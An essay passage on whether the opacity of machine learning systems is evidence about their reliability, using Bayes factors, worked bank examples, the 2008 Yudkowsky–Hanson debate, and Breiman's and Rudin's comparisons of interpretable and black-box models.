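# Does the Opacity of a Machine Learning System Count as Evidence About Its Reliability?

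## What it means for a system to be opaque or reliable

In machine learning, developers set up a calculation with many adjustable numbers, give it examples, and let an automatic procedure change the numbers until the outputs are close to the ones they want. They don't write out the steps that lead from an input to an output. This software is used to translate, read medical images, estimate whether borrowers will repay, and answer questions in fluent prose. Much of it works well, but in most cases nobody can explain in any detail how it arrives at a given output. This is usually called opacity.

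People disagree about what a system's opacity implies about its reliability. Some treat it as a warning. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, quote a researcher who asks how anyone can be sure a model is right with no idea why it predicts what it does. Computational reliabilists reply that a belief in an algorithm's output is justified if the algorithm is reliable, whether or not anyone understands it. One could also argue that the systems nobody can follow tend to be the best ones, or that opacity is just the absence of one kind of evidence and doesn't count for or against reliability. Bayes factors, which compare how probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false, offer a way to decide between these views. But they are little use until "opaque" and "reliable" are clearly defined, because people use both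 words loosely.

### What developers know about a network

Most of this debate concerns neural networks. A neural network consists of matrices, which are tables of numbers called parameters or weights. A large network has billions of these numbers. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. The network multiplies this list by the first matrix, applies a simple fixed operation to the result, passes that on to the next matrix, and so on. The last list is the output.

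Training usually starts from random weights. A program runs an example through the network, and a formula called the objective measures how far the output is from the desired one. The program then uses calculus to find which way to change each weight slightly to reduce the error. It changes all the weights at once, then repeats the cycle many times with more examples. This is called gradient descent. For a large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, the basic objective is to predict the next token, which is roughly the next word or part of a word. People know how this procedure works because, as Gyges points out in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, somebody has to write the code for training to happen.

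A person may know three different things about a network. Its architecture is the kind and arrangement of its parts. Its training procedure is the data, the objective and the rule for adjusting the weights. Its learned solution is the calculation that the finished weights carry out, described in terms a person can use, namely which features of an input matter and how the network combines them. Developers know the architecture and the training procedure because they chose them, but they did not choose the weights. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, traces the characteristic opacity of machine learning to this fact, because the algorithm that sets the weights also determines much of how the problem gets solved.

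The learned solution is usually the only one of the three that is missing, even though developers can normally print out every weight. Zednik notes that developers are still often the first to call for explanations of their own systems. The weights interact nonlinearly, so a single value means little by itself, and many networks represent abstract properties in ways that do not correspond neatly to particular weights.

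For example, a language model's training text includes sums, but there are far too many possible sums for the model to store them all, so a model that adds correctly must contain some method of adding. Gyges describes research suggesting that language models represent whole numbers as positions on a circle or helix and add them by rotation. Researchers found this method by examining the trained network. Nobody designed it, and nobody could have inferred it from the architecture or the next-token objective.

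### Opacity

Philosophers most often start from a definition developed in work on computer simulation. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque relative to a person X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of the "epistemically relevant elements of the process". He calls it essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all. His cases were simulations whose computations are too fast and too numerous for any person or group to reproduce in practice.

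On this definition, a process is opaque only to a particular person at a particular time, and it may stop being opaque when that person learns more. One unknown element is enough to make it opaque, if that element is relevant. Humphreys mentions that one could define partial and full opacity, but does not define them.

Beisbart (2021) argues in *Opacity thought through* that defining opacity as not knowing all the relevant elements of a process fails because it is unclear what counts as a relevant element. If a simulation is divided into a few large steps, each step is plainly relevant, but a scientist can know them all, so the simulation is not opaque. If it is divided into single additions, no scientist can know them all, but it is doubtful that each addition is relevant, so again the simulation may not be opaque. He proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find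 it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Zednik keeps the original definition but specifies that a relevant element is one the person could cite to explain another element or the output, and that different people will need different elements. The two proposals have much the same consequence for a neural network, since under both, knowing its billions of multiplications does not make it transparent if none of them helps anyone explain an output.

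Beisbart's account of opacity is useful because it allows for degrees, and people come to understand networks gradually. Humphreys's account specifies who lacks the knowledge, which is hard to leave out when discussing evidence because whether something counts as evidence is always relative to a person.

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes three forms of opacity: deliberate secrecy by a company or state, technical illiteracy, and opacity that comes from the scale and character of machine learning algorithms. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, shows why the distinction matters. Doboszewski and Elder cite it as a model that is a black box because it is proprietary. Its documentation indicates that the model is simple enough to follow, so publishing it would remove most of that opacity, whereas publishing the weights of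 a large language model removes very little.

One example can illustrate all three forms of opacity. Zednik discusses a system that estimates the risk of a bank loan from data such as the applicant's income, date of birth and address. Suppose the system is a table that assigns points for income, years at one address and so on, which the bank adds up. The developer can follow the whole calculation, so the system is not opaque to her. It is opaque to the applicant, who has never seen the table. It is also opaque to the teller, who enters the data and reads off a risk score, and who may have access to the table but not know how to read it. If the bank replaces the table with a large neural network trained on the same records, the applicant and the teller notice no difference, but the system is now opaque to the developer too.

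Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish two kinds of opacity. A system is opaque in practice if a competent person lacks the time to work through all its connections, and opaque in principle if no human is in a position to understand it. They hold that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are both. The claim about practice is easy to accept, especially since developers may retrain a system before anyone has finished reviewing the previous version. The claim about principle looks too strong. Their main reason for it is that training fixes part of the program without human oversight, but this shows only that nobody has followed the result, not that nobody could. Zednik also reads Humphreys's essential opacity as a practical matter of limited time, money and computing power, which would mean that better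 tools can reduce it.

### Reliability, accuracy and trust

Reliability is a system's tendency to give correct or acceptable outputs on a stated task under stated conditions. Doboszewski and Elder similarly call a tool reliable, under a specified range of conditions, if it produces the right outputs consistently enough. Nobody can say whether a network is reliable without specifying the task, the conditions, and how serious errors would be. The last is needed to decide what counts as "acceptable" or "enough."

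Suppose a bank tests two models on 1,000 past borrowers, of whom 50 defaulted. Model A approves everybody. It is right about the 950 who repaid, so it is 95% accurate. Model B rejects 40 of the 50 defaulters but also rejects 60 people who would have repaid, so it is right 930 times and is 93% accurate. If a default costs the bank ten times as much as a lost customer, A's errors cost 500 units (50 × 10) and B's cost 160 (10 × 10, plus 60). In that case B is much better, despite its lower accuracy. If both errors cost the same, A does better, 50 units to 70, even though it doesn't distinguish between borrowers.

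Test accuracy describes how the system performed on those 1,000 people, while reliability concerns how it will perform on future applicants. The test is evidence about future applicants only to the extent that they resemble the people tested. A recession or a new branch in another city could make them differ, which statisticians call distribution shift. Someone can therefore know a system's test accuracy to a tenth of a percent without knowing much about its reliability in use.

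Trust is different from opacity and reliability because it is an attitude people take toward a system. A person trusts a system when she relies on its outputs or hands a decision over to it. Zednik repeats the common claim that people hesitate to do either when they cannot tell how a machine works. If true, this is a fact about users, and their caution may or may not correspond to anything about the machines. People can also trust a system that fails constantly.

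A system is trustworthy if it deserves to be relied on. Reliability is a large part of trustworthiness, but for most uses it is not enough. A bank's loan model may predict repayment very well but use some data that the bank has no right to use. The bank's shareholders and its applicants will then judge the model's trustworthiness differently. Opacity may well affect the other parts of trustworthiness too. An applicant who cannot learn why the bank refused her has a complaint even if the refusal was correct, but her complaint is about what the bank owes her and is not evidence that the model makes mistakes.

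### Interpretability

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model produces its outputs. The word also refers to research that tries to increase this understanding. An inherently interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation, such as the bank's table of points or a short list of if-then rules. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards, such as a heatmap showing which parts of a photograph most influenced its classification. Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify the computations inside a trained network, typically by altering internal components and observing how the output changes.

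The terms overlap in the literature. Zednik divides the field into building models that never become opaque, which avoids the problem, and "post hoc" analysis of opaque models. The post hoc category includes mechanistic work, since any study of a finished network comes after the fact. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that "mechanistic interpretability" has a broad sense, the search for mechanisms behind a network's behaviour, and a narrower one tied to particular assumptions and methods of intervention.

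All three approaches aim to describe the learned solution, but some do so more directly than others. The table of points is both the model and its description. A heatmap gives only a partial description of the learned solution, which may be wrong. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes mechanistic research as an empirical science of networks. It argues that networks "aren't built; they're grown", so researchers study them much as natural scientists study natural phenomena.

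### Are networks mysterious at all?

Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, reject that picture as mysticism about a known mechanism. They argue that engineers know the structure of these networks because they designed and built them, and also know what the networks are for and which mathematical function they are supposed to approximate. In their view, unpredicted behavior does not make a network mysterious, since pendulums and databases also do things nobody predicted. They add that "understanding" is not a technical term in this context, and that people use it to mystify artificial intelligence in order to sell it.

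Many researchers who study networks say the opposite. Leo Gao, then at OpenAI, said in 2024 that it is "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work". His remark appears in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the dangers of advanced AI. The page contrasts modern networks with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, whose engineers could have explained what every number in it meant. The page also says that interpretability research has not reached a thousandth of that level, but it acknowledges that this figure was not calculated. The figure should be disregarded, though the contrast with Deep Blue does not depend on it.

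Distinguishing the three kinds of knowledge resolves much of the disagreement. Guest and colleagues are referring to the architecture and the training procedure, including its objective, while Gao and the interpretability researchers are referring to the learned solution. The preprint's abstract is compatible with this distinction, since it refers to the function that networks "are asked to approximate", which can differ from the function a given network ends up computing. Chirimuuta, a philosopher of science, accepts both points: networks are not literally black boxes, because their makers know so much about the internal architecture, but exactly how a network arrives at its classifications is often opaque to those makers.

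Guest and colleagues would presumably still object that ignorance of the learned solution is the ordinary unpredictability of a complicated machine, not a failure of understanding. The pendulum is a weak comparison, because a physicist who cannot say where a chaotic pendulum will be in a minute still knows the rule it follows, in a form short enough to reason with. Anyone who has a network's weights can compute its output for any one input exactly (leaving aside any randomness that the developers add on purpose), but they lack a description short enough to use to predict how it will treat inputs that nobody has run.

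Their suspicion about motives has some merit, since there is money in presenting these systems as mysterious, but there is evidently also money in denying that they are. According to If Anyone Builds It, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US President in 2023, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. The firm was answering people who wanted safety guidelines. Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind, said that almost any researcher in the field should have known this was false.

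The learned solution matters most for judging reliability. A bank could train two networks with the same architecture, records and objective, but different random starting weights. Both might score 93% on past borrowers, even though one relies on income and existing debts and the other relies heavily on postcode, which happened to predict repayment in those years. Everything Guest and colleagues say engineers know is equally true of both networks, so the bank can't use it to tell which one will keep working when the neighbourhoods change.

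## Is not knowing how a system works evidence about how well it works?

The bank with two networks cannot tell which of them relies on postcode. Whether this gap in its knowledge should make the bank more or less confident in the networks is a separate question, which people were debating long before current systems existed.

In December 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson were debating on a blog how machines might come to match human intelligence. Hanson (2008), in *Shared AI Wins*, called it "pure fantasy" to expect this from just feeding raw data into the right architecture. The next day Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, recounted a conversation with a man who had no technical background. When Yudkowsky said that his AI work emphatically did not use neural networks, the man protested that they were wonderful because they solved problems and nobody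 had any idea how. Yudkowsky answered that ignorance of a phenomenon is a fact about somebody's state of mind, not about the phenomenon, so the man's ignorance of how the networks solved a problem "cannot be responsible for making them work better". He added that not knowing how your AI works is bad.

The man then said that intelligence was much too difficult to understand, so people had to find a way to build AI without understanding it. Yudkowsky replied that even if they could, they "wouldn't be able to predict any kind of positive outcome from it".

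### The argument step by step

Yudkowsky's answer about the networks is very short. With the missing steps filled in, it might run like this:

1. If a person does not know how a network solves a problem, that is a fact about the person.
2. A network's outputs depend on its inputs and its weights, not on what anyone knows about them.
3. So nobody's ignorance can make a network work better.
4. If something does not make a network work better, it is no reason to think that the network works well.
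5. So nobody's ignorance is a reason to think that a network works well.

Yudkowsky states steps 1 and 3 and clearly relies on something like step 2. He doesn't state steps 4 and 5, but a reader could easily infer step 5 from the exchange, and he would need it to answer someone who thought mystery was a good sign.

Step 2 holds for a finished network. It is less certain over several versions, because a developer who doesn't know why her network makes a mistake will have more trouble fixing it in the next version. This doesn't weaken Yudkowsky's conclusion, because the developer's ignorance can only make later versions worse in this way.

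Steps 1 to 3 also show that nobody's ignorance can make a finished network work worse, though this is easier to miss. So Yudkowsky needs a separate reason for saying that ignorance is bad, and his reason is that people who don't understand a system can't predict that it will do any good. This is a complaint about the position those people are in, and the network itself may be excellent. Doboszewski and Elder explain the usual link between transparency and trust in a similar way. It is hard to find out why an opaque model returned a particular result, or what it would have returned for a different input. Someone without those answers has less evidence than she would like, but it doesn't follow that the missing evidence would have counted against the model.

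### Signs that are not causes

Step 4 is false. Suppose a used-car dealer doesn't know when one of his cars was last serviced. People who neglect their cars also tend to lose the paperwork, so cars with no known history are probably in worse condition on average, and a buyer should offer less for them. The dealer's ignorance is evidence about the engine even though it didn't cause any wear, because neglect can lead to both wear and missing records.

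Something like this could be true of networks, in either direction. A careless developer might neither study her network nor test it properly, in which case ignorance would be correlated with poor performance. But a developer who insists on following the whole calculation has to reject every solution she can't follow, including some good ones, while other developers can choose from all of them. If the wider choice matters much in practice, which only measurement can settle, ignorance would be correlated with good performance. The man in the conversation may have noticed a real pattern of this kind. His mistake would then be to credit the ignorance for the performance, when the wider choice of solutions explains both.

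The difficulty of the task complicates this further. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that large trained matrices probably have no alternative that is easier to interpret, partly because what makes them hard to read comes from the subject matter rather than the matrices. If so, the networks that are hardest to understand will tend to be the ones doing the hardest tasks, where mistakes are also more common. More opaque networks might then have a higher error rate across all tasks, but a lower one among networks that do the same task. Anyone who claims that opaque systems are more or less reliable therefore needs to specify which systems they are comparing.

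### The Bayes factor

For the hypothesis that a system is reliable, the Bayes factor of an observation E is:

P(E, if the system is reliable) ÷ P(E, if the system is unreliable)

To use the factor, a person states her initial confidence as odds and multiplies the odds by the factor. If she gives a system a probability of 0.5 of being reliable, her odds are 1 to 1. An observation with a factor of 3 raises her odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. A factor of 1 doesn't change her confidence, and a factor below 1 lowers it.

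This formula has no term for causes. If 20% of well-kept cars and 40% of neglected cars have no records, then missing records halve the odds that a car was well kept, even though they have no effect on the engine. Likewise, whether opacity is evidence about a system's reliability depends on whether reliable and unreliable systems are opaque at different rates.

### Not looking and looking in vain

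"Nobody knows how it works" can describe two different situations. Either nobody has examined the network, or competent people have examined it with suitable tools and failed to find a sound mechanism, meaning a calculation that they can follow and that should give the right answers.

If finding a sound mechanism would make someone more confident that a system works well, failing to find one has to make her less confident. Her confidence before the search is the average of her confidence after each possible result, weighted by how probable she thinks that result is. If success would take her above that average, failure has to take her below it. Otherwise she could expect the search to raise her confidence, and she should have raised it already.

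Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank is considering a network that reads the handwritten amounts on checks, and gives it a 0.5 probability of being reliable. The bank's engineers can search for a sound mechanism, and they would find one in 30% of reliable networks and 5% of unreliable ones. (They may find a good method for reading digits in an unreliable network and overlook whatever spoils it.) If the search succeeds, the Bayes factor is 0.30 ÷ 0.05 = 6, and the probability that the network is reliable rises to 0.86. If it fails, the factor is 0.70 ÷ 0.95 = 0.74, and the probability falls to 0.42. The bank should expect success 17.5% of the time and failure 82.5% of the time, and the average of 0.86 and 0.42 with those weights is the original 0.5.

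A successful search changes the bank's estimate of the network's reliability much more than a failed one does, because most searches fail even on reliable networks.

If the bank never orders the search, its confidence stays at 0.5. This assumes that the decision not to search is unrelated to the network's quality, which may be false. Suppose the bank wants to search but the vendor refuses, and vendors refuse for 20% of reliable networks and 40% of unreliable ones. The refusal then has a factor of 0.5, so it counts against the network more heavily than a failed search would. If vendors mostly refuse to protect trade secrets, the two percentages will be closer together and the refusal will be weaker evidence.

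The strength of the evidence from a failed search also depends on how good the search is. If the engineers could find a sound mechanism in 90% of reliable networks and 5% of unreliable ones, a failure would multiply the odds that the network is reliable by about 0.11, and the bank's confidence would drop below 0.10. If they could find one in only 3% of reliable networks and 0.5% of unreliable ones, a success would still multiply the odds by 6, but a failure would multiply them by 0.97 and hardly matter.

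Large language models may be closer to the weak search. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, another page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, suggests that a short and complete description of such a model might not exist, since the machinery behind one behavior could be in a thousand places. If that is right, people who look for a sound mechanism in one of these models will usually fail however reliable the model is, so their failure is only weak evidence about its reliability. Failure would be stronger evidence if they had better tools.

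Engineers who search for a sound mechanism may instead find a fault. In the example, the search finds no sound mechanism in 95% of unreliable networks. Suppose this 95% consists of 25% where the engineers discover a fault and 70% where they can't make sense of what they see, and that the corresponding figures for reliable networks are 1% (false alarms) and 69%. Discovering a fault has a factor of 1 ÷ 25 = 0.04, which is strong evidence against reliability. Being unable to make sense of the network has a factor of 69 ÷ 70 = 0.99, which is almost no evidence either way. So the rule that a failed search must lower confidence applies to all the disappointing results taken together. If engineers who would have recognized a fault report only that they couldn't make sense of the network, the bank's confidence can stay very near 0.5.

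Failing to find an explanation does not show that none exists. Yudkowsky complains that people who don't understand intelligence believe they have "a positive knowledge of intractability", when they are entitled to say only that they are ignorant. He thought that the understanding was missing and that people had given up on it too early. Guest and colleagues object to something similar for nearly the opposite reason, since they deny that networks are mysterious at all.

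### Adding a test record

Now suppose the bank also runs the network on 300 checks and it reads all of them correctly. In this example, reliable networks misread 0.1% of checks and unreliable ones misread 5%. A reliable network has about a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of reading all 300 correctly, while an unreliable one has about a one in five million chance (0.95³⁰⁰). The Bayes factor in favor of reliability is about 3.6 million.

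| What the bank learns | Probability if reliable | Probability if unreliable | Bayes factor | Confidence afterwards, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The search finds a sound mechanism | 30% | 5% | 6 | 0.86 |
| The search finds none | 70% | 95% | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| 300 tests, no failures | 74% | 0.00002% | 3.6 million | 0.9999997 |
| The search finds none, and 300 tests, no failures | 52% | 0.00002% | 2.6 million | 0.9999996 |

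The failed search makes no practical difference once the bank has these tests. Each correct reading multiplies the odds by about 1.05, so seven are enough to cancel the effect of the failed search. Even a successful search would raise the odds only as much as about 36 correct readings.

The figure of 3.6 million depends on the assumption that, for a network of a given reliability, the test results are independent of one another and of the search result. The tests could easily violate this assumption. Suppose that the 300 checks came from 30 customers who wrote ten each, and that the network reads a given person's handwriting either correctly every time or wrongly every time. Then the bank effectively has only 30 tests. If the two failure rates now apply to customers, the factor falls to about 4.5, and the bank's confidence after the failed search is 0.77. The test record is still decent,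 but it leaves the bank far from certain, and the failed search now makes a visible difference.

### Screening off

A good test record might make opacity irrelevant by screening it off. Evidence A screens off evidence B from a hypothesis if, for someone who already knows A, learning B does not change the probability of the hypothesis. If a mechanic takes the used car's engine apart and measures the wear on every part, those measurements screen off the missing service records, because the records' absence was only a clue to the wear, which the buyer now knows.

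The 300 tests do not completely screen off the failed search. It still multiplies the odds by 0.74, but the odds are so lopsided by then that the effect is negligible. To screen it off completely, the bank would have to know the failure rate itself. If the bank knew that the network would misread 0.1% of next year's checks, it would learn nothing more about the network's reliability that year from either the search or the tests.

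The words "next year's" matter because the tests are evidence only about conditions like those in which the bank ran them. So far, the example has included only two kinds of network, those that do well everywhere and those that do badly everywhere. Suppose there is also a third kind, which finds the amount by its position on the bank's current check form. It misreads 0.1% of checks now and will misread 5% when the bank redesigns the form. Say the bank initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to the network being reliable on any form, and 0.25 to its being each of the other two kinds.

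After 300 correct readings, the bank can ignore the possibility that the network does badly everywhere. But a position-reading network was exactly as likely to pass as a good one, so the odds between those two are still 2 to 1, and the probability of a good network is 0.67. Three million more checks on the old form would not change that, but the search could. If it finds a sound mechanism in only 5% of position-reading networks, success would raise the probability to 0.92 and failure would lower it to 0.60. The search multiplies the odds by the same factors as before, 6 and 0.74, but its result now makes a noticeable difference even after all the tests, because it helps distinguish two kinds of network that the tests could not tell apart.

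A test record makes knowledge of a system's internals redundant when the system is used in conditions like those of the tests. This holds in other conditions only if the differences don't affect how well the system works.

### Selection among the systems people adopt

Buyers can also unintentionally create a link between opacity and accuracy. Many are wary of systems they can't follow and demand higher accuracy from them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that developers offer 400 interpretable models and 400 opaque ones for the same task. In each group, 100 models are 88% accurate, 100 are 92%, 100 are 94% and 100 are 96%, so both groups average 92.5%. Buyers accept interpretable models that are at least 90% accurate, but only accept opaque models that are at least 95% accurate. They adopt 300 interpretable models with an average accuracy of 94%, and 100 opaque models, all 96% accurate.

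Among the models in use, the opaque ones are two points better, so a person who knows only that a model is in use can reasonably treat its opacity as a good sign. But developers could not improve a model by making it harder to understand. The correlation exists because buyers demand more of opaque models, and it would vanish if they stopped, even if every model stayed the same. Someone who already knows a model's accuracy learns nothing more about how well it works from its opacity.

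The man in Yudkowsky's conversation may well have seen a biased sample of networks. He had heard of networks that solved problems in ways nobody understood, but people had less reason to tell him about opaque networks that solved nothing.

Yudkowsky mentions a different selection effect in the comments under his post. Much of the field had moved on to statistical methods by then, and he liked these because their users could often say, at least in the abstract, what kind of regularity an algorithm assumes and exploits. Yet many people working on general-purpose AI still believed that mysterious algorithms could work, which he called "an obvious selection effect once you realize it". He doesn't explain the remark, but presumably he meant that people who thought they had to understand intelligence first did not launch projects to build it. This effect selects for builders with a certain belief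 rather than for accurate systems, so it is a reason to discount the builders' optimism, but it gives a buyer no evidence about a network that already exists.

### Did the post predict that neural networks would fail?

Readers have since argued less about the logic of Yudkowsky's 2008 post than about whether it made a bad forecast. Developers have built extremely capable neural networks without first working out a theory of intelligence. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* accepts this, and says the field has advanced by finding ways to "grow" AIs, after years of failed attempts to understand intelligence itself. If the post predicted that nobody could build capable AI without such a theory, it was wrong about something very important.

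The post lists five proposals for building AI: run the best available neural network algorithms on a computer as fast as the brain, wait for intelligence to emerge from the internet, type in an enormous number of common-sense facts, copy a brain from detailed scans, or evolve an AI by simulating natural selection. Yudkowsky says that all five are ways for people to convince themselves that they can build AI without knowing how intelligence works. He adds that this belief "is not necessarily false". He thinks that copying a brain or simulating evolution (which might take a computer the size of the Moon) would eventually work, but he doesn't say the same of neural networks.

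Critics put a lot of weight on that omission. They also point to Yudkowsky's comparison with flight, in which he tells the man that it's hard to build a flying machine if all you know is that birds magically fly, and that you need a concept of aerodynamic lift. The Montgolfier brothers are a good counterexample, because their balloon flew even though they thought smoke was lifting it. Yudkowsky was no more favorable to neural networks in other posts from this period. In one, he remarked that they had been failing to produce real AI for 30 years.

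Yudkowsky's defenders answer that he was attacking bad reasons for confidence in neural networks, not the networks themselves. When the man said that networks solved problems, Yudkowsky didn't deny it, and only said that it was bad not to know how. Right after the remark about 30 years of failure, he wrote that he didn't think this fact supported any particular conclusion. In a book chapter from the same year, he granted that neural networks had grown more powerful over decades of tweaking, but objected that they were opaque and that their inventors had not been thinking about long-term safety.

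The post makes no forecast specific enough to score, which is largely why the argument has gone on so long. The defenders are right about what Yudkowsky literally claimed. But someone who read the post in 2008 and believed it would have expected neural networks to disappoint, and would have been very surprised by the next fifteen years. Yudkowsky has admitted to this kind of error about a later forecast. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, had gone further than he thought this type of network would.

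Hanson replied to the post at the time that people should neither underrate nor overrate insight, because some systems "can just be a mass of details", and mastering such a system means mastering the details. He said that anyone hoping for powerful insights should ask how often they occur and how many AI would need, and he did not find the record encouraging. Yudkowsky answered that whether compact insights exist is a very different question from whether anyone is likely to find them in a reasonable time. Another commenter expected that AI would involve a lot of parameter tweaking that nobody understood, which is a fairly good description of what happened.

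If Hanson is right that some good systems are masses of detail, people will find those systems opaque even if they search competently. Hardly any network, good or bad, would contain a mechanism short enough for a person to follow, so, as with the weak search, failing to find one would be almost no evidence against the network. Yudkowsky's distinction matters here too, because a short account that exists but that nobody will find for fifty years doesn't help anyone who has to decide about a system now.

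*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later assessment of the whole debate, quotes Hanson's reply and judges that he was closer to the truth if the question was whether progress would come from many small improvements or a few big insights. It cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who described GPT-4 as a hundred little improvements on GPT-3. If "few insights" meant that a simple architecture would be enough, Yudkowsky was closer, and the post concludes that neither man was clear about what he was predicting. Hanson's "pure fantasy" remark is just as hard to judge. Developers of language models do pour data into a fairly uniform architecture, but that data is a large share of everything people have written, and Hanson had said that AI would need a great deal of accumulated human content.

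The success of neural networks refutes the claim that builders need a theory of intelligence before they can build something capable, and any general rule that a method won't work if nobody can explain why it should. It doesn't refute steps 1 to 3 of the argument, because ignorance didn't make the networks good. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* attributes most of their success to computing power. The developers of AlexNet, the image-recognition network that began the current era in 2012, wrote their code to run on graphics processors, which let them train a far bigger network than they otherwise could have, in about a week. Yudkowsky was badly wrong about the importance of computing power. He had expected algorithms to matter much more than hardware, and guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996.

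The success also doesn't refute Yudkowsky's claim that people who build AI without understanding it can't predict a good outcome. Networks turned out well in many ways, but that doesn't show that anyone was in a position to know they would. Still, the claim is too strong as he put it. The bank doesn't understand its check reader, but after 300 independent tests it can predict with great confidence that the network will read the next check on the same form correctly. It can't predict from those tests how the network will do on a form the bank hasn't designed yet. Yudkowsky, whose example of what might go wrong was an AI that slaughters orphans, was talking about machines that nobody had built, so there were no test results to consult.

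## Do opaque systems work better, or only seem to?

A developer who insists on following her model's whole calculation has to reject some good solutions. People can measure how much accuracy she loses by doing this, and they have been arguing about the measurements for 25 years.

### Breiman's trees and forests

The statistician Breiman (2001) gave the classic statement of the view that we lose accuracy by insisting on models we can understand. In *Statistical Modeling*, he complained that nearly all of his colleagues began an analysis by assuming that a simple formula had produced their data. He preferred to treat the process behind the data as unknown, look for any algorithm that predicted well, and judge it by its errors on cases not used to train it.

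Breiman's main evidence was a comparison of decision trees with random forests. A decision tree reaches a prediction by putting a case through a series of yes-or-no questions, so anyone can trace how it got there. A random forest consists of perhaps 100 trees that vote on the prediction, and the variables each tree may use are chosen partly at random. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave forests an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability, because he thought working out why 100 trees had voted as they did was "a Herculean task".

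He ran both methods on ten data sets, and the forest made fewer errors on every one. These are the error rates for seven of them:

| Data set | Single tree | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| DNA | 6.2% | 3.9% |
| Glass | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Satellite | 14.8% | 8.6% |
| Letters | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |

Breiman concluded that "simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors". He called this the Occam dilemma and advised aiming for accuracy first, then trying to understand the model.

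The gap varies a lot from row to row. On diabetes, with eight measurements per person, the forest was only about one percentage point better. On handwritten digits, where the input is the brightness of 256 pixels, it eliminated almost two-thirds of the errors. More inputs didn't consistently mean a larger gap, since the forest also did much better on the glass data, which has only nine measurements per case, but the later debate has divided along roughly these lines.

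### Three rules against 130 factors

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, replied that a necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth. Her strongest claim is about tabular data, where each column means something to a person, such as age or number of debts. On carefully prepared data of this kind, she says, deep networks and random forests often do no better than a weighted sum or a short list of rules.

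Her best-known example predicts whether a person will be arrested again within two years. An algorithm called CORELS, which her group has been developing, produced this complete model from records in Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
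- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

COMPAS, the proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending, uses more than 130 factors. On the Broward County data, its rates of correct predictions and false alarms are similar to those of CORELS, a short list of if-then rules based on age, prior offenses and sex.

This comparison is less decisive than it looks. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it is opaque mainly because it is secret, not because it is too complicated to understand. The comparison therefore shows only that a licensed model with 130 factors doesn't necessarily predict better than three rules. For the broader claim, Rudin relies on other studies, which found that standard and interpretable machine learning methods predict recidivism about equally well across many crime types and several definitions of recidivism.

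Complexity can also reduce accuracy in use, because more inputs give people more chances to enter data incorrectly. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). Many of those mistakes won't change the score, and a wrong age in a three-rule model could easily matter more than one wrong answer among 130. But Rudin reports that typing errors in COMPAS sometimes determine whether a person gets bail.

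If simple models do so well, why did Breiman's trees lose every time? Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, looks back on his paper and judges that his dilemma is not generally true. She thinks that by "simple" he meant only linear models and decision trees that nobody had optimized. The trees in his table came from CART, a 1984 method that chooses one question at a time and settles for whichever looks best at that point. A tree built this way may need 200 conditions to reach an accuracy that five well-chosen ones could match. CORELS searches for the list of rules with the lowest value of

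(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

Here λ is the penalty for each rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if that rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. There are far too many possible lists to try them all, so CORELS uses theorems to discard large groups at once. It found the best list for Broward County in under a minute. Rudin grants that Breiman didn't have modern computers, which make all this much easier to see.

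She also objects to comparing methods on a fixed data set, because a model that people can read helps them improve the data. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that included free-text trouble tickets and accounts of cables from the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading its models to find and correct errors in the data, and its most accurate models at the end were simple ones. A benchmark with a fixed data set would never show this kind of gain. This is one project described by a participant, but similar gains plausibly occur elsewhere.

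Rudin is an advocate for interpretable models, and some of her evidence is her own experience. She says she has never met a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, despite working in health care, criminal justice, energy and finance, but these fields mostly have tabular data. The popularity of black boxes isn't good evidence against her, though. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says that most people who use machine learning never try an interpretable model. If so, they can't know what they would have lost by using one.

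### The Rashomon set

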